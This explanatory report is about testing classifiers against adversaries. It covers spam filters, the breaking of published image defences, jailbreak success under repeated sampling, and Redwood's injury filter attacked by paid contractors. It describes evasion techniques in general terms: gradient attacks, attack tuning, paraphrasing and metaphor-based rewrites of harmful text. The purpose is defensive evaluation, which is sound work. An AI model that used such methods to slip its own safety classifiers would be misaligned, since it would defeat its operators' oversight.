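# Testing and operating classifiers that people try to evade

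## How an opponent changes what a classifier's test results mean

A classifier is a machine-learning model that gives each input a score and compares the score with a threshold to assign a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless". Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, and antivirus companies use them to catch malware. Companies that offer language models, the systems behind chatbots, use classifiers to catch requests for dangerous help. They also use them to catch prompt injection, which is text that someone places in a web page or document to make a language model that reads it act against its user. In each case, some of the people who supply the inputs want the classifier to fail, and they can keep changing an input until a version gets through.

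Researchers first treated evasion as a problem of its own in spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how early filters did well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up telltale ones with punctuation. Once filters could detect those tricks, spammers switched to new ones.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Suppose a classifier scores each input from 0 to 1 and flags those that score above a threshold, which the operator sets at 0.8. The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The two rates have different denominators, which matters below.

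Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful inputs but also flags more harmless ones, so the operator chooses among a range of error rates by setting the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues' test of a spam filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones shows this trade-off. When they weighted blocking a legitimate message ten times as heavily as letting spam through, the filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones. When they weighted it a thousand times as heavily, the filter missed 165 and blocked 1.

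If you compare two classifiers without fixing the false positive rate, you can therefore pick the wrong one. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that in safety and hallucination detection, letting a language model reason before it assigned a label improved its overall accuracy, but the model caught fewer of the cases it was meant to detect when the permitted false positive rate was very low. Many operators have to work at such low rates, often below 1%.

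### Why most flags can be wrong

A service might receive 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and use a classifier with a 5% false negative rate and a 0.1% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Of roughly 1,095 flags, 95 are correct, so the classifier's precision is about 9%. Precision is low because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, so even a tiny false positive rate can produce far more false flags than correct ones. Catching all 100 harmful requests would still leave precision at about 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 49%.

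Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies the same calculation to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. His example is a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the software catches every intrusion, the false positive rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of the alarms are genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are. Axelsson expected that a security officer facing mostly false alarms would soon ignore all of them. He based this on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, not on experiments in computer security, but the worry is reasonable.

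Precision depends on how rare harm is, so precision measured on a test set does not carry over to live traffic. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, 99.9% of the flags from the classifier in the table would be correct. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, ask evaluators to state the assumed rate of attacks next to the precision. They consider defences against impersonation by faked video or voice. If one interaction in a thousand is an attack, a system that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99.9% of harmless interactions pass has a precision of 47.4%.

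Accuracy, the share of all inputs that get the correct label, hides the problem. The classifier in the table is 99.9% accurate, but a program that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate on the same traffic. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) notes that software for predicting risky behaviour by AI agents can likewise miss much of the risk and still have high accuracy when harmless records far outnumber risky ones.

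### Inputs that an opponent chooses

So far we have assumed a fixed set of harmful requests, of which the classifier misses 5%. A developer usually estimates that rate by setting aside a random part of the collected data and testing on it. The estimate is a fair forecast if future inputs come from the same source in the same way. An opponent breaks this condition by choosing inputs that the classifier misses. He can use requests from the 5%, and he can also rewrite requests from the other 95% to try to get them past the classifier.

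Dalvi and colleagues tested a spam filter against a simulated spammer. The filter weighted each word by how much more often it appeared in spam than in legitimate mail, then added up the weights. The spammer kept the original text of each message and added up to 20 words whose weights indicated legitimate mail. This raised the number of spam messages the filter missed from 94 of 481 to all 481. False positives stayed at 2, so an operator who judged the filter by complaints about blocked mail would not have noticed the change. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, 408 messages got through. The spammer knew the filter's exact weights, which Dalvi and colleagues admit is unlikely in practice, so the experiment is best read as a measure of how much spam could get past the filter if the spammer knew it well.

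They also distinguish an opponent's adaptation from drift, the ordinary change in inputs over time that makes old test results out of date. Methods that cope with drift allow the data to change, but not in response to the classifier. Spam does change in response, because each improvement to the filter alters what spammers send next.

Running more random tests does not show how a classifier will perform against an opponent. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. An opponent who deliberately searches for a failure may find one much sooner. A few hundred or a few thousand random tests are usually enough to estimate a classifier's average performance,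 but random tests cannot estimate the worst case, which is what the opponent is looking for.

### What repeated tries add

An attacker can usually try again after failing. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Even if the attack never improves, a 1% chance of success per try becomes about 10% over ten tries and about 63% over a hundred.

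Real tries are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. A classifier that always gives the same input the same score will block the hundredth copy of a message if it blocked the first, so a hundred identical tries are no more likely to succeed than one. Small variations on a message also tend to fail together. But an attacker who studies failed tries can raise p with later ones, and the true chance may then be far above 63%.

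An attacker's success over repeated tries also depends on how much the requests differ in difficulty. Suppose that attacks succeed on 1% of first tries, averaged over many harmful requests. If every request has the same 1% chance, then after a hundred independent tries at each, the attacker has succeeded on 63% of the requests. If half of them have a 2% chance and the other half none, the attacker has succeeded on 43%. If one request in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do, the figure stays at 1% however many tries the attacker makes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially on any single request, but the average of that chance over many requests can shrink much more slowly because a few requests are very hard.

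The ranking of two attacks can depend on how many tries each one gets. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two jailbreak methods, which are ways to get a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block, against the language model GPT-4.1-mini. The method that did worse on a single try did better when both were given fifteen. The paper proposes measuring how the chance of success varies across requests and extrapolating to larger numbers of tries. Under its model, the share of requests for which all N tries fail falls roughly as N^(−α), where the exponent α depends on how many requests have a success chance close to zero. Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error below 2 percentage points, against about 12 for a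 simpler method. The fitted curve can change if the attack, the model, the judge of success or the set of requests changes. The method also assumes that the tries on each request are independent, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from earlier tries.

The measured success rate also depends on how the tester defines success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, a hundred times in the same words. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if any of the hundred answers passed. All 50 requests succeeded when the test only checked that an answer contained no refusal phrases, but half succeeded when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Nguyen and colleagues point out that picking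 the best of many answers also compounds the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marked 1% of harmless answers as successes, and those errors were independent, about 63% of requests would count as successes after a hundred answers each, even if every answer were harmless.

An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how many tries the attacker had and whether the rate is the share of tries that succeeded or the share of goals achieved. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers choose several numbers of tries in advance and report success at each, along with the success rate per try and some measure of how much the tries differed.

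### Stating who the attacker is

Anyone testing a classifier has to make several assumptions about the attacker, including how many tries he gets. A threat model states what the attacker wants, what he knows, what he can access and what resources he has. Carlini and colleagues group these into goals, knowledge and capabilities. Splitting capabilities into access and resources is useful here because an operator can often restrict one without the other.

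The attacker's goal determines which errors matter. A malware author wants a malicious file to pass the classifier and still work, and he may not care whether harmless files are flagged. Access covers whether he can submit inputs and whether he then sees the score, the label or nothing. Budget covers tries, time, money and skilled help. In the spam experiment, the budget was 20 added words per message.

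The common labels "white-box" and "black-box" describe both an attacker's knowledge of a model and his access to it. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it, though he may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "gray-box" for the wide range in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. It regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as the way to test a system against the worst case.

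NIST also separates attacks by when they happen. In evasion, the attacker changes an input to a classifier that is already trained and in use. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. Poisoning calls for different tests and defences, and the rest of this report does not cover it.

Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is not really testable. If the claim is only "This malware filter is robust", its maker can dismiss any successful attack by replying that the attacker had too much help. An experiment can refute a more specific claim, such as "An attacker who sees only labels and has 10,000 tries will get fewer than 1% of their files through." Carlini and colleagues say that attackers testing such a claim should also stay within the stated threat model. If they step outside it, they may learn something useful, but they have not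 refuted the claim. A developer can therefore cheat by drawing the threat model so narrowly that the claim holds even though real attackers get through by methods it excludes.

Computer security conventionally follows Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883 and assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, because designs are hard to keep secret, slow to replace, and possible for outsiders to work out. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) dropped the assumption that a spammer knows the filter perfectly and gave efficient procedures for learning enough about it to evade it. These procedures applied to linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. A modern neural network is harder to reconstruct, but the attacker only needs to learn enough to get through.

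Carlini and colleagues still allow a secret under the principle if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input can qualify, but a fixed random number that it adds to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out and subtract it.

The convention of testing against an attacker with full knowledge is deliberately pessimistic. A classifier that resists such an attacker will also resist one who knows less, but a classifier that fails the test may still stop ordinary users. An operator who wants to forecast actual losses also needs tests against attackers with more realistic levels of knowledge.

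### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack, such as a published list of jailbreaks or a folder of last year's malware, is fixed in advance without regard to the defence under test. An attacker who knows the defence's design can use that knowledge to mount an adaptive attack, which is created or adjusted to target that particular defence.

Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but failing one is much more informative than passing one. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", because people tuned the existing attacks against earlier defences. These attacks may fail against a new defence merely because nobody has adjusted them.

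The 2004 spam study is an early example of the difference. Dalvi and colleagues built a second filter that anticipated the added words, and it missed only 93 of the 481 spam messages, about as few as the original filter had missed before any attack. But the simulated spammer did not know that the defence had changed and was still attacking the original filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter respond to each other over repeated rounds, the new filter still outperformed the old one, but its performance kept alternating between two levels. Even then the spammer adapted only partly, because he worked from a simplified copy of the filter that he had learned from its outputs.

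An adaptive test can refute a claim of robustness with one successful attack, but it has no natural end, because even a hundred failed attacks show only that these attackers did not find a way through with the skill and time they had. Carlini and colleagues therefore want developers to try as hard as they can to break their own defences, first by asking why existing attacks fail and then by designing new ones based on the answer. According to NIST, the field has a history of publishing defences that had passed only weak tests and that stronger attacks later broke.

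## Image classifiers: thirteen published defences that failed stronger tests

Much of what researchers know about testing against a strong attacker comes from image classifiers. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers evaded ten detectors of manipulated images in 2017, seven of nine new defences in 2018 and thirteen more by 2020. By 2020 most developers were running adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing, so the last thirteen failures show that adaptive tests can also be too weak.

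### How a gradient attack works

An adversarial image is an ordinary image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. For example, the classifier might label a photograph "truck" when a person still sees a cat. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers.

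Researchers define "slightly" by a perturbation limit, written ε. Under the most common rule, the attacker may change every colour value by up to ε. A standard limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 (about 0.031) on a scale from 0 to 1, which equals 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The attacker also needs a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. This number, the loss L(f(x), y), is low when the classifier f gives image x a high probability of having its true label y, and it rises as that probability falls. The attacker's task is then a maximisation problem:

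maximise L(f(x′), y) over all images x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and D is the largest change to any single colour value. Nobody can usually solve this exactly for a neural network, so attackers search for a good solution. The standard search, projected gradient descent, goes as follows:

1. Start from the original image with small random changes inside the limit.
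2. Compute the gradient, which gives for each of the 3,072 values whether raising it would increase or reduce the loss, and how steeply.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has gone past the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often a hundred times or more, and keep the best image found.

In symbols, each round computes x′ₙₑₓₜ = Clip(x′ + α · sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the gradient and Clip does the pulling back.

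A toy classifier shows why such small changes can be enough. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every value with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers every other value by the same amount, the total rises by about 0.96. If he chooses each direction at random instead, most of the changes cancel and the total typically shifts by about 0.02. Random noise is therefore a very weak test, and a classifier that passes it might still be easy to break with a gradient attack.

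Testers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. An attack can fail because no adversarial image exists within the limit, or because the attack missed one that does. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes that bound higher.

### Defences that hide the gradient

A defence can stop a gradient attack without making the classifier robust. For example, if the defence rounds the input, the loss changes in jumps. Between jumps the gradient is zero, so step 3 has no direction to follow. The adversarial images still exist, and an attacker who finds them another way will get through.

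Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for this problem in the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined all nine that claimed to resist white-box attackers but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly while staying within each paper's own threat model.

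The defences hid their gradients in different ways. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This rounding leaves no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence to compute the classifier's output but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient. The gradient was slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. The developers had reported 50% robust accuracy at the 0.031 limit, and the new attack reduced it to 0%.

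Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was of little use for the next. Its developers had dismissed an attack over many more draws as "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over draws, accuracy on images the classifier had originally labelled correctly fell from 32.8% to 0%. A third defence, PixelDefend, first passed the image through a long "purifying" computation that made gradients shrink towards zero or grow extremely large. The same researchers approximated that computation and reduced accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

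The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial images during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. The better known of the two kept 47% accuracy at the 0.031 limit, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower its accuracy below what its developers had claimed. The developers who combined it with thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy, but the combination kept only 30% in the re-test, well below adversarial training alone. They had trained the combined classifier against an attack that the encoding weakened, so the classifier never learned to resist a strong one.

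### Thirteen defences and the attacks that broke them

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each to illustrate a distinct idea. They published their results for every defence they picked. All thirteen failed, but the sample was not random, so we cannot use it to estimate what share of all published defences would fail. The failures do show that peer review was not catching weak tests. The developers of twelve of the defences replied when contacted and confirmed that the attacks worked.

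The table covers seven of the thirteen, all tested on CIFAR-10. The limit was about 0.031 except for the diverse ensemble, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Reported accuracy | After the re-test | What was wrong with the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All (keeps only the strongest signals in each layer), with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Few steps, and no black-box attack aimed directly at the model |
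| Error-correcting codes (several networks jointly spell out a label) | 57% | under 5% | Numerical errors spoiled the gradient |
| Diverse ensemble (several networks trained to differ) | 48% | 0% | Only ten steps |
| New training loss | 24% | under 0.5% | The attack maximised a loss that did not suit the defence |
| Mixup inference (blends the input with other images) | about 57% | 44% | The attack averaged finished failures instead of gradients |
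| ME-Net (deletes random pixels and fills them in), with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | The attack did not average over the random deletions |
| One detector per class | 30% | 11% | The attack tried to fool every detector when one was enough |

Some of these classifiers kept part of their accuracy, but not necessarily because of the defence. Mixup's 44% is about what the underlying model achieved without Mixup, and ME-Net's 32% is below what adversarial training achieves alone. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to find out whether the original tests had been adequate, not to reduce accuracy to zero in every case.

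Tramèr and colleagues defeated the diverse ensemble mostly by tuning an attack and running it for longer. Its developers had listed many attacks, but several were nearly identical. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%, but further steps made no difference. Three runs from different random starts lowered accuracy to 7%. For the remaining images, they switched to an attack that starts from a heavily distorted image the classifier already mislabels and moves back towards the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and a few repeats brought it to zero.

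The Odds are Odd is a detector that adds noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores shift more than they do for ordinary images. Its developers reported that it caught 71% of attacks. A standard gradient attack makes the classifier unusually confident in the wrong label, which helps set off the detector, and running the attack for more steps would not have solved this. Attacks that stop as soon as the label changes leave the confidence too low, so a little noise changes the label back. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an altered image whose internal scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. Once they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught 0% of the attacks.

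No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that no attack can work against every defence. They offer an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is not robust. Many of the developers had reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, but such an attack is effectively static if it isn't adapted to the new one.

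The successful attacks were mostly simpler than the ones the developers had tried. The developers of one detector had attacked it using a single loss that summed four goals, which is hard to maximise because progress on one goal can undo another. Tramèr and colleagues instead built an adversarial image that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, then moved it back towards the original until it passed both of the detector's checks. Accuracy fell to 0% and the detector flagged nothing. All their tools were already in the literature, so they blame the failures on how people tested the defences, not on a lack of techniques. A 2025 re-test of defences for language models found much the same pattern.

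### Checks that expose a broken attack

When an attack fails, the tester needs to know whether the defence worked or the attack was faulty. Carlini and colleagues collected checks for this in 2019. Many compare two attacks, one of which must do at least as well as the other if both are working.

One check is to rerun the attack with twice as many steps. An attack that keeps its best result cannot do worse with more steps, so if it does, the code has a bug. If it succeeds more often, the original run stopped too early and the reported robust accuracy is too high. This check would have exposed that problem in the ten-step test of the diverse ensemble.

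White-box attacks should also do at least as well as black-box ones, because an attacker with full knowledge of the model can always ignore it and run the black-box attack. If the black-box attack succeeds on images where the gradient attack fails, the gradient is probably misleading. This warning sign was already in the thermometer-encoding paper, where adversarial images made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67% but the developers' own white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Random search is a cruder version of the same check, since it should not find adversarial images that a gradient attack misses.

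A third check is to raise the perturbation limit. A larger limit allows everything that a smaller one does, so the attack's success rate should never fall as the limit grows. With no limit, the attack must succeed every time, because the attacker could swap the image for one from another class. A limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same flat grey, so a ten-class classifier can only guess and get 10% right. The error-correcting-codes defence still showed nearly 40% accuracy at that limit, which meant that the attack used to test it was broken. Its developers instead took the downward slope of the accuracy curve as evidence of real robustness. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar sign in a defence for speech recognition, whose developers reported that an attack with no limit sometimes failed. A working attack succeeded every time, and the typical distortion it needed was 46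 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 with no defence.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several of these checks into software. Their six indicators flag:

- a gradient that is zero or that the program cannot compute
- a loss that jumps about under tiny changes to the input
- a success that the attack found along the way and then threw away
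- a search that was still improving when it stopped
- an attack that fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the real one
- an unlimited attack that fails

The discarded successes came from an ordinary programming mistake in the four most widely used attack libraries, which returned the last image of the search instead of the best one. Pintor and colleagues re-ran the tests of seven published defences on 100 images each, fixing the problems that the indicators flagged. Robust accuracies fell from 32–95% to 0–9%. The indicators flagged no problems in two evaluations that were already sound.

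Pintor and colleagues then tested six respected models, five of them from RobustBench, the public leaderboard described below. On those five, unlimited attacks failed for two to five of the ten images tried, and on the sixth they failed for all ten. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable, which seems fair. The failures show that the search got stuck, but not how far accuracy would fall under a better attack, and ten images per model is a small sample.

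The checks detect only known faults in an attack. Carlini and colleagues warn against working through their list mechanically and note that some of the strongest known defences do not satisfy every item.

### AutoAttack and the worst case over attacks

If developers tend to tune attacks badly, one remedy is to take the tuning away from them. Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings:

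- **APGD-CE** is the gradient search described above, except that it adjusts its own step size. It uses cross-entropy, the standard loss.
- **APGD-DLR** runs the same search with a loss built from differences between the classifier's raw class scores. This helps when the probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that the standard loss has almost no gradient.
- **FAB** uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label.
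- **Square Attack** is a black-box attack that changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs no gradient, so a hidden one cannot mislead it.

Croce and Hein give two reasons for mixing attacks. Some classifiers resist one attack almost entirely but are vulnerable to another, and attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. Pintor and colleagues' experiments illustrate the first reason. Against defensive distillation, an early defence that makes the standard loss numerically useless, APGD-CE left 99% robust accuracy and APGD-DLR left 0%. Against one of the detectors, APGD-CE left 3% and APGD-DLR left 68%, so testing with only one of these attacks could have greatly overstated the robustness of one of the two defences.

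The second reason affects how a tester should combine the results. Suppose a tester runs three attacks on 100 images that the classifier labels correctly when unaltered. The attacks succeed on 30, 25 and 20 images respectively, and at least one attack succeeds on 55 of the images.

| Scoring method | Attack success rate (share of images) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three attacks | 25% | 75% |
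| Best single attack | 30% | 70% |
| Worst case over attacks | 55% | 45% |

The mean is the success rate of an attacker who picks a method at random, which is not a threat anyone should plan for. Adding a useless fourth attack would also make the defence look stronger by lowering the mean to about 19%, while the worst case would stay at 55%. The rate for the best single attack applies to someone who uses one method on every image, and the worst case applies to someone who tries all three on each image and keeps whatever works. A white-box attacker can do the latter on his own copy of the classifier before he submits anything, so 55% is the right figure for him.

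A tester can't work out the worst case from the three separate rates. It would be 30% if the strongest attack had broken every image that the weaker ones broke, and 75% if no image had been broken by more than one attack. The tester therefore has to record the result for each image under each attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of scoring, but they add that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the worst case, so the gap in this example is larger than a tester should usually expect. The worst case also covers only the attacks the tester included.

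The leaderboard introduced in *RobustBench* (2020) uses AutoAttack to rank models under shared limits. To enter, a model must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, give the same output every time for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules screen out common causes of hidden gradients, where a fixed set of attacks is least reliable. They make the ranking fairer but exclude many of the defences people propose.

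An automatic score still cannot replace an adaptive attack. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that the hand-built attacks defeated completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs. RobustBench allows for stronger attacks by listing both a model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known from any attack, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. RobustBench also flags a result as potentially flawed if Square Attack does better than the three gradient attacks.

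### Whether small pixel changes matter

Real attackers rarely have to keep each colour value within 8/255 of its original value. A malware author can rewrite any amount of a program as long as it still works, and a spammer only needs a message that people will read. Many attackers also cannot set the classifier's inputs directly or compute its gradients. On this view, years of work on robust accuracy measured resistance to an attack that hardly anyone would use.

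Carlini and colleagues accept that testing against small pixel changes is highly limited and does not match real threats well, but they defend it because it is precise, which makes claims of robustness testable. They argue that a classifier that fails under small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks, though withstanding small changes does not show that it would withstand those attacks.

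The point about precision is convincing, but the claim about realistic attacks is less so, because a real attacker without access to gradients may have fewer options than the simulated one, even with no pixel limit. Robustness to small changes also transfers poorly. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it does not protect against other threat models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and is hard to apply to large models. Defences with mathematical guarantees usually cover only changes even smaller than those people fail to notice.

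The testing methods have carried over to other kinds of classifier better than the defences have. The arguments for scoring the worst case and for comparing a white-box attack with a black-box one do not depend on the inputs being images. Pintor and colleagues also applied their indicators to two malware detectors and a system that recognises spoken keywords.

### Automated testing in 2025 and 2026

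AutoAttack and RobustBench remain the usual reference points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still describes AutoAttack as state of the art, and reports that a differently designed attack gave almost identical results with far fewer steps. That agreement is mildly reassuring about the models it covers. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB from AutoAttack, saying it posed no threat to the models under test. This saves time, but assumes that FAB would not succeed on any image where the other attacks fail.

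*VanillaBench* (2026) used 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, published between 2018 and 2024. The list was used in July 2026 but includes no models from after 2024, which suggests that new entries have slowed.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool, however sophisticated, would be able to evaluate a defence comprehensively. AutoAttack runs the same four attacks every time, so its failures are weak evidence that a program able to write a new attack for each defence would also fail. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do this by asking them to break image defences on their own. It scores the attack's success on each defence from 0% to 100%, so a partial break earns partial credit.

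The benchmark uses image defences because researchers have published many of them and they are generally easier to break than conventional security systems. Any model that did well could produce results worth publishing. *AutoAdvExBench* also treats success as a lower bound on a model's ability to attack other AI systems. This is plausible but not certain, because an attacker facing a commercial classifier may have neither its code nor its gradients. The benchmark dates from March 2025, and scores from models of that time would be a poor guide to what a developer or an attacker could automate in late 2026.

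## A violence filter tested by paid attackers

A program can check whether an attack on an image classifier worked, because testers assume that a small enough change to the pixels leaves the true label unchanged. They can't assume this about text, where changing one word can turn a stabbing into a hug, so someone has to read the altered text and decide whether it is still harmful. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tested a text classifier by paying people to get descriptions of injury past it and timing them.

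*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to build a filter that would never fail, as practice for future AI systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

### The task, the labels and the threshold

A language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The classifier scored the new sentence. If the score was above the threshold, the system threw the sentence away and had the model write another, giving up after 100 attempts.

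A sentence counted as injurious if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would expect. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or cut, and illness and death also counted. Contractors labelled each example "injurious", "non-injurious" or "unsure". In training, Redwood treated "unsure" as injurious to make the classifier cautious.

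Redwood also set a very low threshold of about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier flagged any sentence that scored above it. Its false positive rate was about 25%. A story generator can tolerate that rate because it can write another sentence, whereas a spam filter that blocked a quarter of legitimate mail would be useless. To check whether filtering lowered quality, paid raters compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. They preferred the filtered ones 49–50% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

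Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that much of the classifier's reliability comes from its strict threshold, which causes little loss of story quality. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler says that a story can go in many directions and still be good. He guesses that in a task with less freedom, such a strict threshold would significantly reduce quality.

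### Three rounds of attack

Redwood trained a baseline classifier on ordinary snippets, each made up of a three-sentence opening and its continuation. It then ran three rounds of adversarial training, each with a different kind of adversary. After each round, people labelled the new attacks and Redwood trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. It removed one ordinary snippet for each attack added, keeping the total at 166,210, so a larger training set cannot explain any improvement.

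In the first round, contractors wrote their own snippets on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it described an injury. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the submitted snippets, and Redwood kept the paraphrases that the classifier passed. This produced data faster because people can check a paraphrase much more quickly than they can invent an attack.

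In the third round, contractors used a rewriting tool. They started with a snippet that described an injury and had to lower its score while keeping the injury. The tool highlighted the words with the largest gradients, which were most likely to affect the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The tool searched for useful changes, much as a gradient attack on an image does, while the contractor made sure that the text still described an injury. In one logged session against the classifier from the first round, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.002 in 23 minutes.

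| Source of the attacks | Snippets used for training | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors without the tool | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Labellers rejected more than half of what the unaided contractors submitted as injuries, so a tester who accepted the contractors' claims without checking them would have badly overcounted the classifier's failures.

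Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied some of the contractors, reports that the best attackers had a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning and a lot of patience. Euphemisms, double negatives and other basic tricks failed. The contractors did better with metaphor and with passages that left the reader to infer the injury. Once they found an attack that worked, they tried variations on it. Surge AI was describing its own service, but Redwood's researchers also noticed that contractors reused tactics.

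### How long a failure took to find

To compare the classifiers, Redwood had contractors attack all four with the tool over 14 days. Each contractor got one classifier a day, in random order and without knowing which it was. Rewrites now had to score below the real threshold of about 0.002 instead of 0.05. Other contractors checked that each successful rewrite still described an injury. In a smaller experiment, Redwood tested the baseline and final classifiers with and without the tool.

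| Average time per failure found (95% interval) | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

These figures come from the latest version of the paper, dated November 2022. The abstract of the conference version, Ziegler (2022), *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, gives the same figures with the tool but a tripling of the time without it. The latest version gives a factor of 2.2 for that increase (interval 1.5 to 3.5), so a tripling is possible but no longer the best estimate.

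Three rounds of training raised the time an unaided contractor needed to get past the classifier from 20 minutes to 44. A contractor using the software tool needed only 26 minutes against the final classifier, so the tool undid most of the gain from training.

Later classifiers also caught most of the rewrites that contractors had written to fool earlier classifiers. Rewrites written to fool the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, which suggests that the final classifier's remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had failed to remove.

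### Why the miss rate stayed the same

On ordinary snippets, the training made no measurable difference. Of the 100,033 snippets Redwood collected, 2,447 described an injury, and the baseline and final classifiers each missed 2 of these. That is a false negative rate of about 0.08%, but with only two misses the true rate could plausibly be between 0.01% and 0.3%, so a real improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

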